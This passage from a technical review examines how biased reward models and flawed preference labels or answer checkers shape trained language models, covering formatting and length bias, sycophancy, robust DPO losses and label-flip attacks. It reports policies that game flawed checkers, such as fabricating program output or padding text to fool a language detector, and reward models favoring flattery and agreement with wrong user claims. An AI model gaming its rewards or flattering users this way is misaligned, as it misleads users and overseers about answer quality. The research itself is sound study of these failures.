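Zhang and colleagues also measured the bias in trained policies. In one experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five responses to each of 59,000 prompts, and each reward model chose the best and worst for DPO. All the resulting policies used more bold text and lists than the starting model. Those trained with a biased reward model generally moved further in the direction of its bias. But the policy trained with the baseline reward model also moved in that direction, so deleting every pair with the pattern did not prevent the effect. The baseline still had a slight preference for bold text, and it may have rewarded other qualities that tend to come with formatting.

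A second experiment compared offline and online training, using a reward model with both biases and a starting model that used less formatting. Offline DPO used all 60,000 prompts at once. Online DPO went through them in three rounds of 20,000, with new responses from the current policy and an updated reference policy in each round. After its first round, the online policy used about as much bold text and as many lists as the offline policy did after training on three times as many prompts. By the end, the online policy and a policy trained with PPO both used considerably more than the offline policy. Online and offline DPO made the same number of calls to the reward model, so additional labels can't explain the difference between them. The updated reference policy probably contributed, since it allows the optimal shift to grow with each round, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect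 from that of fresh responses.

Formatting can become more common even when the labels show no preference for it. In *Helping or Herding?*, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in a dialogue dataset contained lists. After reinforcement learning, lists appeared in around 50% of responses from the model trained with a group of reward models, and from the models trained with each of three individual members of that group. Lists may accompany some other quality that the labels favor, or the reward models may all have extrapolated in the same way. Comparing how often lists appear in preferred and rejected responses would not have predicted the increase.

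The way developers construct pairs can also introduce a format bias, even when labelers make no mistakes. If one model always supplies the preferred response and another the rejected one, any habit that distinguishes the two models predicts the label. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) finds that a simple classifier can often tell the models in such pairs apart by features such as bold text and hash marks. A loss that normalizes for length reduced the use of length as a shortcut. But one pair of Olmo 2 models whose responses differed little in length still produced disappointing results after DPO, and style is a likely reason, according to the paper.

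### Flattery, hedging and agreement with the user

Tone is harder to isolate than length, because rewriting an answer in a warmer tone usually changes other things too. To control for this, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite each response twice, first to add a feature such as flattery and then to remove it from the result. The paper compared the two rewrites with each other, so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. It did this for length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions per feature and three human judgments per pair. It tested reward models and AI judges but did not train a policy.

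AI judges chose the sycophantic rewrite about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A Bradley-Terry model with sycophancy as its only feature would give sycophantic responses a bonus of 1.1 to 1.7 if trained on many such AI labels, and about zero if trained on human labels. The rewrites were deliberately effusive, though, so the bonus for the milder flattery in ordinary responses would presumably be smaller.

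The study's four reward models chose sycophantic responses slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of individual pairs. Most of these disagreements must have canceled out, so they would do little to make a policy trained on these models flatter more. On vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs and clearly favored the vague or jargon-heavy responses. Across all five features, the average correlation was 0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with human choices.

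Some of this preference can be traced to the training data. When only one response in a pair used jargon, it was labeled the better one 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. In the controlled pairs, the reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people's preference for lists in those pairs was about as strong, so the models' preference for them was not an error.

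Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on additional pairs in which one of the features had been added to the rejected response. The models' disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness, 17 for jargon and 3 for length, but rose by about 4 to 5 points for lists and sycophancy. The models had not scored responses with lists or sycophancy too high before this training, and afterwards they scored them too low. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, so this benchmark would not have detected either the improvement or the damage.

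Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether such biases persist in four recent reward models, including the leader on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They also tested an older one based on DeBERTa. On school mathematics problems, the older model favored verbose answers. Several of the newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, penalized verbosity so much that they sometimes ranked a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one. A reward model with a length bias may therefore favor shorter answers rather than longer ones.

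All five reward models penalized expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began by admitting uncertainty, their accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. They also preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer, and they tended to favor answers that agreed with the user. Fein and colleagues tested this tendency on questions that a reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favored it in 24% to 63% of cases.

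Fein and colleagues tried to remove each bias from the reward model's internal representation. They averaged the activations separately for responses with and without a feature, took the difference as the direction of the bias, and subtracted each response's component along it. This reduced the biases related to length, hedging and position, with little loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. It did not work for the bias towards agreeing with the user. Wrongful agreement fell only when justified agreement fell too or something else got worse, which suggests that the two kinds of agreement are closely entangled in these reward models. The researchers also tested the length correction in best-of-n sampling, where it helped on most measures, but they did not train a policy.

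### When suppressing one bias strengthens another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) did train policies, and found that correcting for length made a model less accurate and more confident. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against one of the recent reward models from the previous study, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

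| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Neither accuracy on multiple-choice questions nor the policy's tendency to give in to users showed a statistically significant change. In the control runs, which had no penalty, stated confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the level of the starting model, so the penalty caused the decline. A bias in the reward model does not always carry over to the policy. Fein and colleagues had found that this reward model gives hedged answers lower scores, yet the policy's stated confidence did not change in the control runs.

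Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to a shift in what the policy can exploit. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and the reward model already gives confident answers higher scores. A simple case of the closed-form solution shows how this can happen. Suppose length and confidence are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy and have a correlation of −0.5, because hedged answers are longer. The reward increases by 0.2 for each unit of either, and $\beta = 0.1$. The optimal policy is then 1 standard deviation longer and 1 standard deviation more confident than the reference policy. If developers remove the length bonus, the optimal policy becomes 1 standard deviation shorter than the reference policy and 2 standard deviations more confident. Confidence rises even though its own bonus is unchanged, because the length bonus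 had favored longer answers, which tend to hedge.

The experiment fits this account but doesn't prove it. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 points. The penalty may have lowered accuracy directly, for instance by discouraging the policy from working through what it knows before it answers. A model also becomes overconfident if its accuracy falls while its stated confidence stays about the same. Applying the same penalty with a reward model that is neutral towards hedging could separate the two explanations.

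Other pairs of features could produce similar substitutions. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to people describing personal conflicts in which other readers had judged them to be at fault. The responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty might therefore also favor agreement with the user, although there was no clear sign of this in the GRPO runs.

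Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the true reward of every test response is known. In the proof, they hold the test responses, rewards and correction fixed and change only the reference policy. All test scores stay the same, but the trained policy improves in one case and gets worse in another. Measuring true quality and the other unwanted features on the trained policies does distinguish the outcomes. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough of this evidence to show that it had removed a bias without strengthening another.

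Lamparth and colleagues give an example using an earlier correction, which estimates how reward varies with length across a dataset and subtracts the estimated curve. Across all prompts, it lowered the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, the four recent reward models favored shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. Only the comparison within a prompt affects the policy, because training reweights responses to the same prompt against each other. Using one of the corrected reward models to choose the best of several answers to mathematics problems lowered accuracy by 3.6 points compared with the uncorrected model. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model by best-of-n sampling or a short training run with at least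 two different starting models, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the outputs.

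## What do label smoothing and robust DPO losses correct?

Several variants of the DPO loss are designed to limit the harm from wrong labels. The two simplest, cDPO and rDPO, need only an estimate of the flip rate, and their formulas differ by little more than a sign. Later methods try to identify the wrong labels. Nearly all of this work assumes that labels are flipped at random, so it matters how well each method handles random flips and how it behaves when a labeler's errors are systematic.

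### Opposite corrections for the same flip rate

For a recorded pair, let $m = \beta\,[u_\theta(y_w) - u_\theta(y_l)]$ be the policy's reward margin in favor of the response that the label marks as preferred. The DPO loss is $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$, and $\ell(-m)$ is the loss the same pair would have with its label reversed. For a flip rate $\varepsilon$, the two corrected losses are

$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m), \qquad L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

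Label smoothing (cDPO) adds some of the loss for the reversed label, while rDPO subtracts it and rescales the result. Chowdhury and colleagues derive cDPO as an approximation to the exact negative log-likelihood of a recorded label, which is $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\sigma(-m)]$ if labels flip at random. By Jensen's inequality, cDPO is an upper bound on this quantity. They derive rDPO by requiring the loss averaged over possible flips to equal the DPO loss on the correct label. This holds because, if $m$ now refers to the correct label, the average loss contains $\ell(m)$ with the coefficient $\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon} = 1$, and the terms in $\ell(-m)$ cancel.

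The two losses move the fitted probabilities in opposite directions. If a response wins a share $q$ of the labels for a pair, and the policy can match each pair freely, the fitted win probabilities are

$$\text{cDPO: } \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,q, \qquad \text{rDPO: } \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The cDPO expression applies the formula for random flips a second time, and the rDPO expression inverts that formula. With 20% of labels flipped, a response that truly wins 90% of the time wins 74% of the labels, which is the probability ordinary DPO fits. cDPO lowers the fitted probability further, to 64.4%, and rDPO restores it to 90%. The true reward gap of 2.20 becomes 1.05 under DPO, 0.59 under cDPO and 2.20 under rDPO.

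The gradients explain how this happens. Let $s = \sigma(-m)$ be the probability that the policy's implicit reward gives to the response that the label rejects. DPO pushes the policy towards the recorded label with weight $s$. The gradient formulas of Chowdhury and colleagues simplify to a weight of $s - \varepsilon$ for cDPO and $s + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$ for rDPO. At a flip rate of 20%:

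| Loss | Push towards the recorded label | Average push towards the correct label | Fitted probability when labels show 74% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $s$ | $s - 0.20$ | 74% |
| cDPO | $s - 0.20$ | $s - 0.32$ | 64.4% |
| rDPO | $s + 0.33$ | $s$ | 90% |

In the third column, $s$ is the probability given to the response that the correct label rejects. Random flips reduce the average push by 0.20. The constant in rDPO pushes towards both right and wrong labels, but right labels are four times as common, so on average it adds back exactly 0.20. The constant in cDPO reduces the average push by another 0.12.

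Smoothing still helps against overconfidence in single labels. When each pair has one label, DPO can always lower its loss by widening the margin, even if the label is wrong. With cDPO at 20% smoothing, the gradient is zero at a margin of 1.39 and reverses beyond it, so training on a single label doesn't widen the margin further. However, random flips already act much like a stronger KL penalty, and smoothing strengthens that effect instead of undoing it.

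The correction in rDPO has drawbacks. However well the policy already fits a label, the loss's push to widen the margin never drops below 0.33 at a flip rate of 20%, or below 2 at 40%. On a single pair, the loss therefore has no minimum and keeps falling as the margin grows. The loss makes sense only when a policy has to compromise between many labels, and a policy flexible enough to memorize individual pairs has more reason to memorize them than under DPO. The loss also varies more from sample to sample. For a pair with a margin of 1, flips give the rDPO loss a standard deviation of 0.67 at a flip rate of 20% and 2.45 at 40%, by the variance formula of Chowdhury and colleagues. This variation is why the number of labels needed still grows as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$.

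A wrong estimate of the flip rate can also cause errors. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the rate is known and propose choosing it by cross-validation in practice. In the example, an assumed rate of 10% turns the observed 74% into 80%, which is a partial correction. An assumed rate of 26% turns it into 100%, and any higher rate leaves no finite fit. In simulations by Luo and colleagues with a linear reward and correct labels, DPO's relative error was 0.162, while rDPO's was 0.445 because it assumed a positive flip rate.

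*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* proposes UDPO, which minimizes the exact negative log-likelihood that cDPO approximates. With the right flip rate and enough labels, it also recovers the true preference probability of 90%. Unlike rDPO, it pushes only weakly on labels that the policy strongly contradicts. At a flip rate of 20%, its push peaks at 0.33 when the margin is about −0.7 and falls to 0.02 at a margin of −5, where DPO's push is 0.99. The paper proves that overestimating the flip rate does no harm if the better response always wins when there are no flips. That assumption fails for the 90% pair, and an assumed flip rate of 30% would again drive the policy's preference probability to 100%.

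### What a single label can reveal about a flip

A global flip rate gives the share of labels that are wrong but doesn't identify which ones. Finding them requires other evidence about the right answer, which usually comes from the policy itself. If a policy trained on all the labels strongly prefers the response that one label rejects, that label is suspect.

There is a limit to what this can achieve, even for someone who knows the true reward. Luo and colleagues consider a pair with a true reward gap of $d$ and one label that is as likely to be flipped as not. The best possible rule for deciding whether it was flipped is wrong with probability

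$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}.$$

That is 10% for a pair where the better response truly wins 90% of the time, and 40% for a pair where it wins 60% of the time. People sometimes prefer the response that usually loses, and their labels look exactly like flips. At a more realistic flip rate of 20%, a label against the better response in the 90% pair is a flip with probability $0.18/0.26 = 69\%$. In the 60% pair, the probability is only $0.12/0.44 = 27\%$, so a method that reversed every such label would mostly be reversing genuine preferences.

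Luo and colleagues also prove that identifying every flip in a dataset of $n$ pairs requires reward gaps of order $\log n$. For 20,000 pairs, that means a gap of about 9.9, at which the better response loses one comparison in 20,000. If a fixed share of the pairs has gaps below some constant, the chance that any given method finds all the flips goes to zero as the dataset grows.

### Four ways to act on doubtful labels

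Dr. DPO uses distributionally robust optimization, which guards against a range of departures from the observed data rather than assuming a single flip rate. It does not identify individual flips. Luo and colleagues group it with cDPO and rDPO because all three treat every comparison alike.

ROPO alternates between training the policy and discarding the pairs with the highest loss. This works only if wrong labels have higher losses than right ones midway through training, and Liang and colleagues, who proposed ROPO, show that the DPO loss separates them poorly. Suppose 30% of labels are flipped, and take two pairs, one labeled correctly and one flipped, in which the better response wins 60% of the time. The correctly labeled pair is guaranteed a lower loss only if the policy's probabilities are already within 4 percentage points of their final values.

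They therefore replace DPO's weight, which keeps growing as the policy disagrees more with a label, with

$$\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\; s\,\big(1 + \alpha(1-s)\big), \qquad \alpha \ge 1.$$

With $\alpha = 9$, for example, the weight peaks when the policy gives the rejected response a probability of 56%, and falls to 36% of its peak as that probability approaches 100%. ROPO can discard a pair with a wrong label but can't reverse the label. It also samples new responses to make up for information lost with the discarded pairs. In experiments with Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, its win rate fell by at most 4% when 40% of labels were flipped.

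*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) goes further and allows for flipped labels. After a warm-up with ordinary DPO, the method subtracts a running average from each pair's margin and divides by a running standard deviation to get $z$. It then computes a score for a correct label, which rises with $z$, a score for a flipped label, which falls with $z$, and a score for a tie, which is highest when $z$ is near zero. A softmax turns these scores into weights on three losses, which are the DPO loss, the DPO loss with the label reversed, and a loss that discourages a large margin in either direction. The more one weight dominates, the more this weighted sum replaces ordinary DPO for that pair. Because $z$ measures the margin relative to the average, a pair can count as evidence of a flip even when the policy agrees with its label, if it agrees less strongly than usual.

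RW-DPO, from Luo and colleagues, gives each pair its own reliability weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the recorded label as

$$w\,\sigma(m) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-m).$$

At $w = 1$ this is ordinary DPO, at $w = \tfrac12$ the pair has no influence, and at $w = 0$ the label is reversed. Giving every pair the same weight, $1-\varepsilon$, would give the UDPO loss. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the weights, with a penalty that keeps $w$ at 1 wherever the policy agrees with the label or contradicts it only mildly. The method rescales the margins by their spread but doesn't subtract the average, so only actual disagreement with a label can lower its weight.

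In simulations with a known reward, Luo and colleagues flipped labels only on pairs with a reward gap of at least 3.5. RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the correct labels. PLC-DPO flagged 99% of the flips but also 15% of the correct labels, so about two thirds of its flags were false alarms. These flips were easy to detect because an unflipped label almost never favors the lower-reward response when the gap is that large.

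### Random flips in a language model

Luo and colleagues also compared the methods on a real language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B fine-tuned on chat data. They trained it for two passes through 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with 0% to 30% of the labels flipped at random, and gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. A separate reward model compared each policy's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a DPO policy trained on unflipped labels. The win rates below are averages over three seeds, and the accuracy is the share of unflipped test pairs that the policy ranks correctly.

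| Method | No added flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | Mean with flips | Mean accuracy with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% | 40.7% | 65.2% |
| cDPO | not run | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| rDPO | not run | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% | 45.3% | 64.6% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% | 54.0% | 62.4% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% | 54.1% | 63.0% |

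In the first three rows, as the theory predicts, smoothing produced a worse policy than no correction, and rDPO recovered part of the win rate lost to the flips. Accuracy ranks the methods in almost the reverse order, with cDPO best and the two per-pair methods worst. Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the reward gaps, which cDPO shrinks and rDPO enlarges, so much of the difference in win rate may come from how far each policy moved. All runs used the same $\beta$ and amount of training, so a lower $\beta$ or a longer run might have helped cDPO.

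After one pass through the data, DPO, cDPO and rDPO had almost equal mean win rates against the same reference policy, between 29.3% and 30.4%. Early in training, the policy's margins are all close to zero, so each loss weights all pairs about equally and the three losses have similar effects. The per-pair methods already had higher mean win rates, about 39%, but their win rates fell steeply as flips became more common. RW-DPO's win rate dropped from 46.2% at 10% flips to 31.6% at 30%. Its stability in the table therefore depends on training long enough for the margins to become informative.

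It is less clear why PLC-DPO and RW-DPO did so well. They performed equally well even though RW-DPO found flipped labels more precisely, which suggests that their advantage did not come from finding them. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped labels and 11% to 13% of the others, and at most half of its flags were right. Its settings in these runs also kept every weight above 0.54, so it could nearly remove a suspect pair's influence but never reverse the pair. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. That comparison is somewhat unfair to PLC-DPO, because Luo and colleagues recorded RW-DPO's weights during training but recomputed PLC-DPO's corrections from the finished policy. That policy may have already memorized some of the flipped labels.

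Both methods also beat DPO when no flips were added, so correcting added flips can't explain all of their advantage. UltraFeedback's original labels may contain errors and near-ties that the methods handle better, or the methods may improve training in some other way. Cho and colleagues also found gains for some methods without added flips. They trained three models on UltraFeedback and tested them on prompts from the same dataset. Win rates against ordinary DPO were 47% to 50% for cDPO and rDPO, 48% to 51% for Dr. DPO, 49% to 59% for ROPO and 52% to 59% for PLC-DPO. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, ROPO and PLC-DPO again did better than rDPO on the largest model. These methods may be good general-purpose training losses, but a higher win rate is weak evidence that they correct label errors.

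### What the same losses do to a consistent bias

Suppose a labeler makes no random errors but picks the longer of two equally good responses 55% of the time. With an assumed flip rate of 20%, rDPO turns this into

$$\frac{0.55 - 0.20}{0.60} = 58\%.$$

The formula treats any uneven split as a stronger preference weakened by random flips, so it raises the length bonus from 0.20 to 0.34. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy's responses become 3.4 standard deviations longer instead of 2. UDPO fits the same 58% because it inverts the same formula. cDPO fits 53%, which reduces the increase in length to 1.2 standard deviations, but smoothing also shrinks the reward for quality, so the policy improves less.

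If the labeler has the same length preference and also flips 20% of its labels at random, the rate in the labels is 53%, and rDPO correctly restores it to 55%. rDPO is designed to recover the labeler's own preferences, so the length bias remains.

A developer could easily apply the wrong correction, because random and systematic errors can produce the same overall error rate. Labeler B from the earlier example labels 800 of 1,000 pairs correctly, and in the other 200 it chooses a longer but worse response. A developer who checked its labels against human judgments would find an error rate of 20% and might enter that as the flip rate. The table shows the effect on a reward model whose only feature is which response is longer.

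| Treatment of labeler B's labels | Fitted chance that the longer response wins | Length bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, for comparison | 50% | 0 |
| DPO | 70% | 0.85 |
| cDPO with a flip rate of 20% | 62% | 0.49 |
| rDPO with a flip rate of 20% | 83% | 1.61 |
| Discarding the 20% of pairs with the highest loss | 87.5% | 1.95 |

The last row imitates the filtering step in ROPO. After fitting, the model predicts that the longer response will win, so the 300 pairs in which labeler B chose the shorter response have the highest loss. Labeler B is always right when it chooses the shorter response. The filter therefore discards 200 correct labels and keeps all 200 wrong ones, and the accuracy of the remaining labels drops from 80% to 75%. A real reward model also picks up on quality, so the filter would keep many of the pairs in which the shorter response is clearly better. But the pairs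 with the highest loss would still tend to be those where a correct label goes against the bias.

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO have the same weakness, because they too assess each label using a policy trained on all of them. This is reasonable for random flips, because the majority pattern is still mostly right. But a consistent bias is part of that pattern, so the policy learns it, and both methods then count labels that disagree with the bias as mistakes. In the earlier wedge example, no labels disagree with the bias.

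Labeler B's errors can be corrected exactly with two flip rates instead of one: 0% when the longer response is better and 40% when the shorter one is. The longer response's share of wins then becomes $(0.70 - 0.40)/0.60 = 50\%$, which is the true share. FA-DPO, the method of Xu and colleagues, lets the flip rate vary between pairs, but Luo and colleagues point out that it is consistent only if its model of the flips is right. That model can't represent errors towards the longer response. The two rates would have to come from trusted human labels, because they can't be estimated from the labeler's own choices.

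### Simulations with feature-dependent flips

In the simulations by Luo and colleagues, feature-dependent flips were most likely in pairs where the first response had a higher value than the second on a feature unrelated to the true preference. These errors are systematic but not a directional bias, since the chance of a flip didn't depend on which response was truly better. When the features were normally distributed, the fitted weights kept their direction, much as they did under random flips. The flips did change the weights' direction when the features were skewed. The table gives the angle in radians between the fitted and true weights for the skewed case.

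| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| DPO | 0.277 | 0.424 | 0.645 | 1.016 | 0.591 |
| rDPO | 0.278 | 0.427 | 0.647 | 1.016 | 0.592 |
| RW-DPO | 0.242 | 0.376 | 0.625 | 1.022 | 0.566 |

The rDPO correction did not change the direction of the weights. It reduced the relative error from 0.666 to 0.556 by restoring some of the size the weights had lost. When the fit is biased, this increases the rewards along a wrong direction.

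RW-DPO did better when flips were rare. At a flip rate of 10%, it removed 28% of the extra error that the flips had caused. At 40% it was slightly worse than DPO, and averaged over all four rates it removed only about 6% of the extra error. Even this modest gain relied on a validation set with correct labels, which a developer may not have. Luo and colleagues chose each method's settings by how well it fit those labels. If the same biased labeler had supplied the validation labels, this step would have favored the settings that best reproduced the labeler's bias.

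### Flips that an adversary chooses

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* observes that earlier robust methods mostly address random noise or shifts in the data, and proposes a defense against deliberate flips. If a policy's log-probabilities are linear in some features, reversing a pair's label changes the pair's gradient by $\beta$ times the feature difference between the two responses, regardless of what the policy has learned. The defense can therefore calculate before training how much harm a flip on each pair could do. It then removes or down-weights the pairs where a flip could do the most harm, without judging whether the labels are correct.

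Removing high-impact pairs works best when the adversary has concentrated the label flips on them. Against flips that steer the policy towards a target, removal helps more when combined with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Removal also requires an upper limit on the number of flips, and it discards useful information if the labels are correct.

The selection ignores the labels, so a misleading majority can't corrupt it the way it corrupts a loss-based filter. But the selection wouldn't remove an AI labeler's length bias. If the labeler adds the same bonus for every extra word, the remaining pairs show that bonus just as the removed ones did, and a reward model fitted to them learns the same preference from fewer examples.

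### When denoising does worse than ordinary training

Li and colleagues tested how well RIME, a denoising method, handles feature-dependent label errors when simulated robots learn to walk or run. RIME keeps labels that are close to the reward model's prediction and reverses those that differ strongly from it. Li and colleagues compared it with three methods that do not correct labels (PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE), using eight types of noise and flip rates of 10% to 40%.

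RIME was not consistently the best method in 94% of cases on the running task, 63% on one walking task and 56% on the other. RUNE tended to be the most stable, and SURF often did worst. SURF creates additional labels from its own reward model's predictions, which Li and colleagues suggest amplifies errors in the original labels. The filtering example has the same risk, because a model trained on wrong labels helps determine which labels are used.

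Feature-dependent noise was harder for RIME than random flips on some tasks and easier on others. On the running task with 30% of labels flipped, RIME's average return was 473 under random flips and 182 when the flips fell on the pairs that were hardest for the reward model to separate. At 40%, the figures were 309 and 2. On one of the walking tasks, with 30% of labels flipped, the average return was 363 under random flips and 663 when the flips were between movements that a neural encoder represented similarly. Each figure averages only five runs that varied widely, so the individual comparisons are uncertain. Still, the range of results makes it hard to predict from the flip rate alone whether RIME will work.

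Mislabeling nearly identical movements probably does less harm because it teaches the reward model little that is wrong. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern with real AI labelers, vision-language models that compared images of a cart balancing a pole. The smallest, with 7 billion parameters, was wrong on 46% of pairs, but mostly where the two images looked alike. The policy trained on its labels reached a return of −201, where zero would be perfect, compared with −2,237 for a policy trained with the same share of random flips. A 32-billion-parameter labeler was wrong on only 7% of pairs, yet its policy did worse than one trained with 7% random flips (−158 against −22). The larger labeler's result comes from a single run, so it is only weak evidence that a few errors on certain pairs can do more harm than the same number of random errors.

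## Which systematic errors does a policy learn to exploit?

Some systematic errors ruin a policy, while others that are just as common barely affect it. The clearest controlled evidence on why comes from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as arithmetic. Researchers know which answers are correct, so they can build a checker with a chosen flaw and track both the policy's reward and its real accuracy. This is rarely possible with preference labels, because there is usually no independent record of which response is better.

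Two differences limit how well the results apply to preference training. A checker marks each answer separately as right or wrong, whereas a preference label ranks two responses. A checker also marks new answers throughout training, so the policy can find the checker's flaws by trial and error. The policy can't do this in offline DPO, so online training is the closest match among preference methods.

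### Planted errors in an arithmetic checker

Egashira and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. At each of 500 steps, the model wrote four answers to each of 64 new problems, and a checker gave every answer a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm, a relative of GRPO, compares each answer with the others to the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

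Training makes answers with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. With a correct checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. The researchers then repeated the training with flawed checkers and tested each model on 500 new problems.

| Flaw in the checker | Accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy, OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
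| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that contain a displayed formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and wrongful rejections mostly delayed learning, although OLMo still fell well short of its usual accuracy when the checker rejected half of its right answers at random. A policy can learn to avoid what triggers a systematic rejection. When the checker rejected displayed formulas, the models stopped writing them and then learned arithmetic as usual. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese,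 while OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both then improved, but later than with a correct checker.

Systematically accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. By about step 50, the checker that tolerated near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer the models wrote. When all four answers to a problem receive a reward of 1, every advantage is zero and the models learn nothing from that problem. Accuracy then stalls but doesn't collapse, because the checker still rewards correct answers.

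The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted the quality of the trained policy. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, keeping only those above the true value or only those below it. The new checker made strictly fewer errors, but training with it produced worse policies, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that accepting near misses on only one side pushes the policy to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

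### How much random error checked rewards tolerate

Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. If the errors are random, a right answer earns on average

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

more than a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of flawed checkers and explain that subtracting the group's mean reward removes everything except this difference, so random errors scale the signal by $J$. If both rates equal $\varepsilon$, then $J = 1-2\varepsilon$, the factor by which random flips shrink a close preference. Theory predicts slower learning when $J$ is positive, no learning when it is zero, and collapse when it is negative.

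Some models can learn despite a great deal of random error. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4. The training setup matters too. With a KL penalty, a fixed number of passes through the data and no limit on the size of each policy update, random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. A weaker signal does more harm in this setup because the policy can't train for longer to compensate, and the KL penalty keeps it from reaching the accuracy that clean rewards would give.

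The direction of the errors may also matter. In code generation at $J = 0.3$, accuracy was 20.8% without errors, 16.0% when most errors were wrongful rejections, and 14.6% when most were wrongful acceptances. OLMo showed the opposite pattern on the arithmetic task.

A model can tolerate random errors in its rewards partly because of what it already knew. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on entirely random rewards raised its score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, not far below the 29.1 points from correct rewards. Llama models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that the benchmark had leaked into Qwen's training data. Given 60% of a problem's text, the model could reproduce the rest for more than half of the problems. This is a reason for caution about the whole literature, because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy use a Qwen model.

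### Why "Certainly" caused a plateau and "python" a collapse

The checker treated the two words identically, but the models learned different habits from them. With "Certainly", they opened with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. With "python", they wrote what looked like a computer program and made up its output, since they couldn't run it. For the sum above, the trained model gave −33.054, but the correct answer is 79.637.

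Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with the trigger's conditional advantage. They computed each answer's advantage from its true correctness, then averaged it over all answers that contain the trigger. A positive value means answers with the trigger tend to be better than other answers to the same problem. They tested the measure on about 60 three-token phrases, each of which appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. For each phrase, they trained a separate model with a checker that accepted any answer containing it. Four of these runs show the pattern.

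| Phrase that the checker always accepts | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
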